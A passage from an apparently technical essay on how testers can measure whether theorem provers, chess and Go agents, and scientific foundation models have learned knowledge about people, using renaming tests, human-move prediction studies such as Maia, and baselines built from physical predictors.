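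This also limits which provers the design suits. Minimo trains without any human text, so "sees" is as meaningless to it as "r1", and the test should find nothing. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which was trained on synthetic theorems. The test should find nothing there either, and AlphaGeometry's geometric language could not express the story anyway. A zero from AlphaProof would be hard to interpret. Words such as "believes" may be rare in its pre-training text, and it learned to choose steps that lead to proofs, so the steps it favors for an unprovable goal may be close to arbitrary.

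### Renaming the words

In the second design, the tester keeps all the axioms, so the prover can finish the proof. The tester then replaces "Sally", "sees" and "believes" with neutral symbols throughout and measures how much the prover's success rate changes. Renaming does not change the logic, so a prover that relied only on the logic would do equally well on both versions.

Many provers are sensitive to wording in general, so a drop in the solve rate does not necessarily have a social cause. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote 488 competition problems in about 5,700 ways and used Lean to confirm that each version was equivalent to the original. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original validation problems but only 71.1% when given a random rewrite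 of each. On the test problems, its solve rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. Some rewrites also renamed variables and hypotheses, but these figures combine renaming with other changes.

Familiarity may explain part of the difference between the two sets, because Ren and colleagues used the validation problems in training but not the test problems. Famous puzzles could cause the same problem. A prover trained on many copies of the muddy children puzzle may do worse on a renamed version because the wording is unfamiliar, so the tester should write new stories.

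The tester also needs a version with the same logic and familiar words that are not about people. In this version, a machine receives updates and stores a record, and "stores" replaces "believes". These success rates are invented:

| Wording | Names | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | Sally, sees, believes | 60% |
| Machines | server, receives, stores | 58% |
| Neutral | c1, r1, r2 | 45% |

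At most 2 of the 15 percentage points lost between the first and last rows are specific to people, because the prover also does 13 points better with words about machines than with neutral symbols. A 2-point gap could easily be chance, so the drop is not good evidence of social knowledge.

Several details can distort the comparison. A prover may read "believes" as one token and a made-up symbol as three, so the tester should try many random symbols of similar length. Training can also remove the effect. Kripner and Straka randomly rename hypotheses and goals while training NanoProof, which should make it less sensitive to such changes. Some older provers convert each statement into a graph of its structure. Olejniczak and colleagues note that this naturally captures the irrelevance of variable names, so finding no difference with such a prover reflects its design rather than what it has learned.

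### Predicting the author's next step

The third design tests for knowledge of how people write proofs, without a story about belief. The tester gives the prover a state from a human-written proof and calculates the log loss on the author's next step. Kripner and Straka have already extracted 92,927 proof trees from Mathlib, with the state before each step. The trees store the proofs in a simplified format, so the tester should check each step against what the author originally typed.

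A prover can choose the same step as the author simply because no other step works. Cases are informative when several steps would finish the proof and the author chose one out of habit or style. The tester can find these cases easily in Lean by running each candidate step and keeping those that succeed.

Suppose any of three tactics would close a goal, and the author used "linarith". The prover gives "linarith" a probability of 0.30 and the other two 0.10 each. Among the tactics that work, the author's choice has a share of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, for a loss of 0.74 bits. Choosing evenly among the three would give a loss of 1.58 bits, so the prover does better by 0.85 bits. Some of that gain may only reflect how common "linarith" is, so the tester should also compare the prover with a baseline that uses only how often Mathlib authors use each tactic. Any remaining advantage shows that the prover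 predicts when authors choose a tactic as well as how often.

Most Lean provers have been trained on Mathlib, so the tester needs proofs that people wrote after the prover's training data was collected. The tester also needs to check that people did write them, because Lean proofs written by automated systems would not be evidence of human habits. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that two such systems, Aristotle and AxiomProver, have each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

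A good score would support the claim that the prover has learned how Mathlib's contributors work, but would not show that it can track what anyone believes. Reinforcement learning may weaken the prover's knowledge of how people write proofs, because NanoProof's reward favours short proofs whether or not a person would write them. Kripner and Straka partly counteract this by still mixing human proofs into the training. They have released the whole training pipeline, so a tester could score the prover before and after reinforcement learning to measure how far it moves from human habits.

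## Scoring a game agent's predictions of human moves

People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free chess site that records every move along with the players' ratings and clock times. A tester can show a chess agent a position from one of these games and check whether it picks the move that the person played. The test requires no stories about people's mental states and no changes to the agent. It can show what the agent has learned about human behaviour, but not whether the agent tracks beliefs, since both players see the whole board.

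### Accuracy and log loss

The simplest score is move-matching accuracy:

accuracy = (positions where the agent's top move is the one the person played) / (all positions).

Move-matching accuracy ignores how confident the model was. In a position where half of all players castle and half push a pawn, one model might give the two moves probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while another gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Both models predict castling, so both match half the players. But the first has an average log loss of 1.0 bit per move and the second 2.8 bits, because the second model's loss is large whenever someone pushes the pawn. Log loss therefore favors a model whose probabilities are close to how often people choose each move.

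### The task-competence baseline

People usually try to win, so an agent that tries to win will often choose the same moves, even if it has never seen a human game. In chess, if one player captures a queen and the other can safely recapture, almost everyone does, and so does any decent program. An agent's task-competence baseline is how often it matches human moves just by being good at the game.

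The baseline score, from an agent that plays well but knows nothing about people, can be high. Suppose 30% of positions have one obvious move, which people play 90% of the time, and the other 70% have four equally good moves, which people choose equally often. This agent would match people's moves in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 44.5% of positions. Random guessing among 32 legal moves would match about 3%, so a tester who compared an agent only with guessing would greatly overestimate what it knows about people.

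Researchers estimate the baseline for real chess by running strong programs, usually Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, through the same test, because no formula gives it. Stockfish searches ahead, and the version researchers tested in 2020 scored positions with rules that human experts had developed. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learns only from games against itself, so it provides a baseline less influenced by human knowledge.

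### The Maia study

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether chess programs predict the moves of players at particular skill levels. They sorted Lichess games into nine bins by rating, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games where both players were in the same bin. The average Lichess rating is 1525, and about 10% of players are above 2000.

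They drew 10,000 games from each bin, leaving out the fastest types of game. They also removed each player's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. About 500,000 positions remained in each bin.

The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. All the versions whose results they reported predicted stronger players better, and the one with the deepest search matched 1900-rated players about 5 percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones. Weakening Stockfish did not make it play like a weaker person, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players.

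They also tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The best matched 46% of human moves, but accuracy barely changed with the players' skill. The version that Leela's developers rate at 2700, on a scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a set of networks called Maia. Maia has an architecture based on Leela's, but it learns to predict the move that a person played instead of the best move. Each of the nine networks trained on 12 million games from one rating bin. The table shows where some of the models were most accurate:

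| Model | Rating of the players it matched best | Accuracy on those players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
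| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the skill level it had trained on, and less accurate for weaker and stronger players. The lowest accuracy for any Maia network was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and this was as high as Leela's best.

### What the shape of the curve shows

A model whose accuracy peaks at a middle skill level has to favour both the good moves that players at that level find and the mistakes that they make but stronger players avoid. Good play alone does not easily explain such a peak. Stronger players find good moves more often, so a program that only looks for good moves should match them more often, as Stockfish did. A program that plays badly may match weak players slightly more often, as early versions of Leela did.

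Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, retested these models on about 107,000 positions, with the players in three groups by rating. Their results, as percentages of moves matched, make the contrast clearer:

| Model | Below 1600 | 1600–1999 | 2000 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
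| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |

Maia 1100 predicts players' moves less accurately as the players get stronger, while Stockfish and Leela predict them more accurately on the same positions. Maia 1100 must therefore have learned something that fits weaker players in particular, since its decline can't be due to stronger players being harder to predict.

Leela's curve was nearly flat in 2020 but rises in this retest. The top group includes stronger players than the 2020 test did, but the curve also rises between the lower two groups, so the flat curve in 2020 may depend on the choice of games. This does not change the conclusion, because good play alone would produce a rising curve.

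A flat curve is weak evidence in either direction. A program that matches only the obvious moves could produce one. So could an agent that has learned habits common to players of all levels, since knowing them would raise its accuracy at every level. The evidence of such learning would be higher accuracy than that of programs that play equally well but have never trained on human games.

### Predicting mistakes

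Mistakes are especially informative because a program that plays well is unlikely to choose them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish's evaluations to measure how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning, and defined blunders as moves that reduced it by at least 10 percentage points. All the models were less accurate on worse moves, but every Maia network was almost always more accurate than every version of Leela, including on blunders.

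They also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also received information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. The Maia networks did much worse on this task. A model can therefore be good at predicting people's moves without being good at predicting when they will blunder.

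Predicting what groups of people do was easier. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the best network was 76.9% accurate at predicting whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered, compared with 50% for guessing. Some positions reliably cause mistakes, and a network can learn to recognise them.

### Agreement between models

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the Maia networks with each other. Any two chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, although they had trained on players of different strengths. This suggests that players at different levels share many habits, but the networks also share an architecture and a training method, which could make their choices more alike.

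The strongest version of Leela chose the same move as the strongest Stockfish in 47% of positions and the same move as 1900-rated players in 46%. Good play alone could therefore explain its match with the human players.

The same version of Leela agreed with Maia 1900 much more often, in 63% of positions. One likely reason is that Maia always picks the move it rates most typical, while real players often choose something else. A tester should therefore score an agent against the moves people actually played, because scoring it against Maia's predictions could make it look far more human than it is.

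### The effect of tree search

Maia makes its predictions without searching ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search of ten simulated continuations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. They concluded that search makes a model worse at predicting people's moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that this depends on how closely the search follows the human-trained network. At each step, their search explores the move a with the highest value of

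Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is the average result the search has found for move a, and p(a) is the probability that the human-trained network gives that move. The count n(a) is how many times the search has explored move a, and N is the total for all moves. Raising c keeps the search closer to the moves that people tend to play and gives less weight to the estimated results.

Search with 50 simulated continuations and c = 2 raised Maia 1900's accuracy on players of its own level from 53.2% to 54.3%, but with c = 0.5 accuracy fell to 52.4%. Search improved Maia 1100's accuracy by only 0.2 points at best, and with c = 0.5 it lowered accuracy from 51.1% to 47.4%. For a Go network trained on professional games, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. Jacob and colleagues suggest that search helps most with stronger players because they plan further ahead.

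An agent trained by self-play does not learn p(a) from human games, so p(a) does not tie its search to human habits. A tester should report results for both the network alone and the full agent.

### Agents that cannot take a rating as input

Comparing Leela with Maia in this way may be unfair, because Leela has no input for the rating of the player whose move it should predict. It returns the move it ranks highest, so this test would not reveal whether it had learned the mistakes that 1100-rated players make. A single Maia network has no rating input either, but it was trained only on games by players of one level.

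The objection is fairly weak for Leela itself, which has never trained on a human game. It played badly early in its training, but its mistakes were not much like people's. The weakest version in the table matched the moves of even 1100-rated players only 26.3% of the time.

The objection matters more for an agent that learned from human games and then trained to win, such as AlphaGo Master, a Go program that beat top professionals 60–0 online. Its preferred moves may reveal little of what it learned about people. To look for that knowledge, a tester could train a probe to predict a player's move from the network's internal activity and the player's rating. The probe would itself learn from human moves, so the tester should train the same kind of probe on a self-play network and an untrained one for comparison.

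*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes LLAMIA, a system that connects a language model to the internal state of a chess agent and accepts a rating in words. LLAMIA did not train on human moves, but 12 skilled players rated it about as human-like as Maia and identified it as a program in only 39% of trials. This shows that a rating input can bring out human-like play without such training. However, the language model may have learned from text what mistakes weaker players make, so the result does not show that the chess agent had learned this too.

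With a rating input, the tester can also easily create matched pairs by keeping the position the same and changing only the rating. Tang and colleagues did this with Maia-2, a single network that replaces the nine separate ones and takes both players' ratings as input. Changing the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. In one puzzle where the player could checkmate in one move, Maia-2 gave the winning move a probability of 0.22 for a player rated 1100 and 0.45 for a player rated 1900.

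### AlphaGo Zero

Go offers a closer comparison between learning from people and learning from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. The team also trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games, then tested how well each predicted the moves in professional games.

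The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, and a larger version predicted 51.3% after 40 days. But AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player. It beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

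AlphaGo Zero matched about half of professional moves without training on any human games, so the task-competence baseline in Go is at least that high. The network trained on human games did only 3 to 5 percentage points better. Its lead might have been larger if it had been trained on professional games, since it predicted 60.4% of moves in amateur games it had not seen.

AlphaGo Zero's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 51.3%, most likely because the larger version played better. The rise must have had a cause other than learning about people, so an increase in an agent's accuracy during training doesn't by itself show that the agent is learning about them.

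AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of the professional games better than the human-trained network did, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. The winner depends heavily on who has the better position, which a strong player can judge without knowing much about people. Accurate predictions about human games are therefore not always evidence of knowledge about humans.

People's moves in recent games may match programs' moves partly because people have learned from programs. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of people who initially learned from machine players made more machine-like moves than all-human groups, and the difference remained three generations of learners later. If chess and Go players have changed in the same way, a self-play agent will match human moves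 more often in recent games than in older ones, without having learned anything about people.

### Newer models

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues introduced Allie in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie takes the sequence of moves so far and both players' ratings, and predicts the next move, how long a person will think and when they will resign. It works only with chess, but its developers started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model.

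Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 884,049 positions from games of blitz, a fast form of chess, that people played on Lichess in 2022. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used the same set to test Maia-3, which has the best result so far. The scores were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
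| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |

These figures cannot be compared with those from 2020 because the newer set contains only blitz games, comes from a different year and includes many players rated above 2000. Maia-3's improvement over the original Maia is therefore the 5.5 points in this table, not the difference between 57.1% and the 52.9% that Maia reached in 2020.

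Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a general language model, by giving it the record of each game as text. It did better than Maia although, as far as they knew, its developers had not explicitly trained it to play chess. But its training data probably included many records of human games, so its score does not show that training on general text about people helps a model predict their moves. The header in the example prompt named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. If the researchers used this header throughout, it may have made GPT-3.5 worse at predicting weaker players' moves.

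Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 predicted human moves with 54.0% accuracy when it received only the current position and 55.4% when it also received the previous seven positions. Apart from a few rules such as those on repetition, a player does not need to know the earlier moves to find the best move, but people's earlier moves can reveal their plans and weaknesses. A gain from move history is therefore another sign that a model has learned about players as well as about chess.

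Accuracy appears to level off at around 50% for weaker players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players are too inconsistent for any model to do much better. An agent that scores 50% on them may be close to the limit, so a tester needs a model trained on human moves for comparison.

Log loss can show improvements that accuracy understates. Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves. Maia-2's average perplexity was 4.07 (about 2.0 bits per move), compared with 4.67 (about 2.2 bits) for the best original Maia network.

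### Running the test on a new agent

A tester can adapt the Maia study to a new agent as follows:

1. Collect human games that the agent has not trained on. For a self-play agent, older games are better because the players had learned less from strong programs. Use one type of game, since Lichess rates players separately for each type. Tang and colleagues note that a player rated 1800 in rapid chess is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz.
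2. Sort the games by rating and remove openings and rushed moves. Keep enough positions in each bin to distinguish a difference of one or two points from chance.
3. Choose the readout in advance. The network's move probabilities before any search are a good main measure, and the move after search can be a second one.
4. Calculate accuracy and log loss for each bin. A self-play agent may be far too confident as a predictor of people. The tester can correct for this by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling them to add up to 1, choosing the power on a separate set of games. This changes the log loss but not the top move.
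5. Run the same test on self-play programs of several strengths, including one about as strong as the agent, and on a model trained on human games. Maia can fill the second role in chess. For Go, *Matilda* (2026) uses a version of the program KataGo that trained on human games and takes a player's rank as input.
6. Compare the curves. Accuracy that peaks at one skill level, or is well above that of equally strong self-play programs at every level, is evidence of human-specific knowledge.

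The tester should then run a separate test on positions where the typical human move is a mistake. To find them, the tester can start with positions many people have faced, identify the most common move at each skill level, and keep those where, by a strong engine's estimate, that move lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Most positions that recur this often come from the opening or the endgame. Endgames are safer to use because players may have memorised their opening moves.

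A strong agent will rarely choose the mistake as its top move, so its accuracy on these positions will be close to zero however well it models people. The tester should instead compare the probability the agent gives the typical mistake with the probabilities it gives other moves that are about equally bad. Suppose the agent gives the best move a probability of 0.80, the typical mistake 0.10, and three equally bad mistakes 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. The typical mistake gets half of the 0.20 that the agent gives to bad moves, while an even split would give it a quarter. If this pattern holds over many positions, the agent's probabilities distinguish tempting mistakes from other equally bad ones.

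Programs may also make typical human mistakes, because any player that doesn't look far enough ahead may choose a move that is punished several turns later. The tester should therefore repeat the calculation with weakened versions of Stockfish and early versions of Leela, and keep only the mistakes that these programs don't also favour. Overlooking a bishop's long retreat might be one. If the agent still favours the typical human mistake in these positions, this supports the claim that it has learned how people go wrong in them, but not that it can predict how people will respond to its own moves.

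## Looking for traces of people in scientific models

People made every move in the Lichess games, so a network trained on those games obviously learns from people. Scientific models train on measurements of things like proteins, land and electricity use, where the human influence is harder to see. People affect these data through what they do and what they choose to record.

### Activity and attention

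Electricity demand falls at weekends because offices and factories close, and traffic pollution often falls then too. Hardly anything in nature repeats every seven days, so a weekly cycle in a measurement is good evidence of human activity. Satellite images show human activity more directly, as roads, fields and rooftops.

People also decide what to measure. Biologists have sequenced mice and the bacterium *E. coli* far more thoroughly than most species, and air-quality sensors cluster in cities. A model trained on the resulting data learns these choices along with the biology or chemistry.

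A model can reproduce either kind of trace without learning anything general about people. A forecaster that copies last week's electricity demand will reproduce the weekend dip, but it would also reproduce the dip from a machine that shuts down for maintenance every seventh day. Better evidence comes from testing the model where copying fails, such as on a public holiday that falls on a Wednesday or in a city unlike any in the training data.

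### Proteins from well-studied species

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict some of the letters from the others, which requires no text in a human language. Its probabilities for the letters combine into a likelihood for the whole protein, and designers often treat a high likelihood as a sign that the protein will work well.

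Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that the likelihood a protein language model assigns to a protein sequence depends partly on the species it comes from. Sequences from some species score systematically higher, regardless of the type of protein. Valence Labs, a drug-discovery research group, reports in a summary of the study that species explained 26% to 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

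A tester can calculate such a figure by collecting versions of the same proteins from many species and subtracting the average log-likelihood for each type of protein from each version's log-likelihood. If the remaining scores have a variance of 100 overall and 40 around each species' own average, species explains 60% of the variance.

Ding and Steinhardt traced much of the bias to the unequal representation of species in popular databases. These databases grew without any plan for sampling proteins evenly across evolution (Arcadia Science, 2024). But an uneven database is not enough to show human influence. *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models* reports that UniProt, a major protein database, has twice as many sequences from bacteria as from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Bacteria might simply have more kinds of protein. A tester could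 check by training copies of a model on differently balanced samples and seeing whether the bias changes with the sampling.

The bias matters to protein designers because raising a protein's likelihood can push it towards the versions found in well-studied species and away from useful adaptations in rarer ones. But it is weak evidence of knowledge about people. The model has learned which sequences are common in its data, and nothing in its input indicates which organisms people farm, fear or find convenient to study. Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned about manipulation, and such a bias would be of no use for that.

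### Income and population from satellite images

AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, summarises a year of observations of each ten-metre square of land as an embedding of 64 numbers. A tester can fit a small readout that predicts income or population from these numbers. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting the average for every place scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

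*Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (Gong, Srivastava et al., 2026) used AlphaEarth embeddings to predict 14 characteristics of neighbourhoods in six US metropolitan areas. R² was 0.74 for the share of commuters who drive alone, 0.69 for obesity, 0.44 for household income and 0.16 for cycling to work. These results show that the embeddings contain a lot of information about how people live.

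These scores are weaker evidence of general knowledge, because Gong and colleagues chose the test neighbourhoods at random, so most had similar neighbours in the training set. Some of the score may also come from recognising the city. New Yorkers drive to work much less than Houstonians, so a readout that can tell New York from Houston can predict some of the variation. When the team fitted and tested the readout within Houston alone, the average R² for travel was only about 0.15.

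Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AEF-Econ*, used stricter tests on 36 Chinese cities. They first split the locations within each city at random, then held out whole regions, and then held out whole tiers of a ranking that runs from the largest economic centres to smaller cities. They also combined AlphaEarth with data on population, night-time lights, businesses and streets, and trained a network to compress everything into a new embedding. The table shows the average R² of a linear readout over 14 quantities:

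| Input to the readout | Random locations | New regions | New city tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth alone | 0.635 | 0.301 | 0.160 |
| All data, no network | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.561 |
| All data except AlphaEarth, no network | 0.799 | 0.745 | 0.606 |
| All data, untrained network | 0.803 | 0.736 | 0.534 |
| All data, trained network | 0.885 | 0.802 | 0.620 |

AlphaEarth alone loses more than half its score in new regions and three-quarters in new city tiers, so much of what the readout learned was specific to the kinds of city it was fitted on. Six of the 14 quantities, such as vegetation and temperature, describe the land surface, so these averages do not measure only social knowledge.

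The untrained network has the same design as the trained one, but with random weights. It still scores 0.803, because random weights scramble the input without destroying most of the information, and the readout learns to unscramble it from up to 200,000 labelled examples. Training the network adds only 0.06 to 0.09. A tester who saw only the 0.885 could easily credit the network with performance that comes from the data and the readout. Much of it comes from the data here, because some of the quantities, including population, come from the same sources as the inputs.

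*A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020) had already turned this effect into a method, MOSAIKS, which passes satellite images through random, untrained filters and fits a simple readout to the result. In predicting outcomes including income and house value, it was competitive with leading networks trained for each task.

A readout of house prices can fail badly in a new place. A version of Hou and colleagues' trained network had an R² of 0.763 on random locations but −14.4 on new city tiers. The predictions still ranked neighbourhoods moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.50, but R² also penalises errors in the overall price level. If three homes cost 10, 12 and 14 and a model predicts 20, 22 and 24, the order is perfect but R² is −36.5. A tester should report both measures, since a model may correctly predict which areas are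 more expensive but get that city's overall price level wrong.

Adding text to the training raised the house-price score to about zero. A language model had written that text, describing each area's businesses and labelling them from "basic" to "high-end", so the improvement came partly from knowledge expressed in language.

AlphaEarth also contains some such knowledge. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's training data included an annotated map of US land cover and Wikipedia articles linked to locations. The researchers also trained versions with fewer sources, adding the map and articles last. A tester who wanted to know what a model can learn about people from physical measurements would need a version trained without the map and articles.

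### Electricity demand on holidays

A time-series foundation model takes a series of past values and predicts the next ones. Its developers train it on many different series so that it can forecast a new one without further training.

Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, tested Google's TimesFM 3.0 on a university building in Delft. Their simplest weekly baseline copied the demand from the same hour a week earlier, and TimesFM's average error was about 43% lower when it had calendar and weather inputs. TimesFM did almost as well overall with only past demand as input, so it did not need calendar inputs to achieve a low average error.

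The extra inputs improved the forecasts for holidays, when the previous week is a poor guide, but slightly worsened those for workdays and weekends. An average over all days hides this difference. But the test covered only 57 days, so it can't have included many holidays. The team also added the calendar and the weather at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

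In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) gave the models Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS the past electricity demand of a German region, along with temperature, sunlight and an indicator for Sundays and public holidays. To separate the effects of these inputs, they withheld them in every combination and averaged how much each one changed the forecast.

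Suppose a model predicts 8.0 gigawatts with neither weather nor the indicator, 8.4 with weather alone, 6.8 with the indicator alone and 7.0 with both. The indicator lowers the forecast by 1.2 without weather and by 1.4 with it, so its average contribution is −1.3. Weather raises the forecast by 0.4 without the indicator and by 0.2 with it, so its average contribution is 0.3. The two contributions add up to −1.0, the full change from 8.0 to 7.0.

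Hertel and colleagues found that both models used the weather and calendar inputs sensibly, but this doesn't show that the models contain knowledge of what a holiday is. The calendar indicator is 1 on Sundays as well as holidays, so a model can learn from dozens of Sundays that demand falls when the indicator is 1, then apply that pattern to a holiday on a Wednesday. A harder test would use a separate holiday indicator and leave all earlier holidays out of the model's input. But the indicator would then be a column of zeros ending in a one, with nothing to show what the column means. If the forecast didn't change, that would be little evidence about what the model had learned about people.

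Physical series make a useful comparison. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) evaluates the same models on solar power, wind power and electricity demand in Texas. A tester could add the day of the week as an input to all three. This should improve only the demand forecasts, because sunlight and wind do not depend on the day of the week. If it improves the wind forecasts just as much, something is wrong with the test.

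### The physical-predictors baseline

A tester should begin with a human quantity that physics does not determine, such as income or the drop in demand on a public holiday. Population density is less suitable because people tend to settle on flat land near water, so a model that represented only terrain would predict some of it.

The tester then measures how well physical predictors perform by themselves. For a map, these might be elevation, climate, soil and distance to the coast. Buildings do not belong in this baseline, because people put them there. For electricity, the baseline can include weather and day length but not the day of the week. The hour tracks both the sun and people's routines, so the tester should report results with and without it. The tester should also check location separately, because a readout can memorise which areas are rich. Brown and colleagues do this with a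 baseline that receives only coordinates.

The tester should hold out whole regions or periods, as Hou and colleagues did with regions, and fit every readout on the same examples. If the model's output is an embedding, the comparison also needs an untrained network of the same shape. These results for income in new cities are invented:

| Input to the readout | R² |
|---|---|
| Physical predictors | 0.15 |
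| Physical predictors and untrained network | 0.27 |
| Physical predictors and trained network | 0.35 |

The trained network adds 0.20 to the physical baseline, but 0.12 of that requires no training. Only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the model learned something useful for predicting income.

Errors in the human data also limit the score. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) uses AlphaEarth to map wealth in 25 African countries, with survey data from about 16,600 places. To protect privacy, the survey organisers randomly shifted the recorded locations by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside, so even a perfect model's predictions would sometimes be compared with data from the wrong village.

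Passing all these checks would show that training helped the model represent something related to income, such as how large and closely packed the houses are. It would not show that the model uses this information as a general rule, because the link to income comes from the readout, which the tester fitted.

### Testing which rule a model extends

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) develop a test of the rules a model tends to apply to new problems. They fine-tune the model on a few examples that many different rules would fit, then look at how it handles new cases. The rule it tends to apply is its inductive bias.

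Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five squares. The model has learned to predict the walker's next move (left, right or stay) from a list of earlier moves. The walker's state is the square it is on. To test whether the model tracks this state, the researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled walks. They do this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original model each time.

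If the model tracks the square, it should always give the same label to two walks that end on the same square. Labels for walks that end on different squares should match only about half the time, because the labels are random. One score measures whether the model treats walks to the same square alike, and the other measures whether it distinguishes walks to different squares. Both are necessary, because a model that labels everything 1 would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues scale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

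All five types of trained network made only legal moves on the five-square line. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling states apart. An LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Near-perfect predictions therefore did not guarantee that a network used the underlying state on a new task.

The main experiment was about planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described their shapes, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine their motion in Newton's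 theory. The model often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states and different predictions for those in similar states.

The team also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of gravity and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, the search found a different, nonsensical formula. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the team gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The task was solvable, so the transformer had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning a general law of gravity.

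That result may depend on how the researchers trained the transformer. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) instead used continuous coordinates, added noise in training and limited how far back the network could look. On a simpler set of orbits, a network that could look back only a short way developed an internal representation of the Newtonian force, while one that could look back further fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. A failure on the test is therefore evidence about a particular trained model and doesn't show that models of its kind can't learn the rule.

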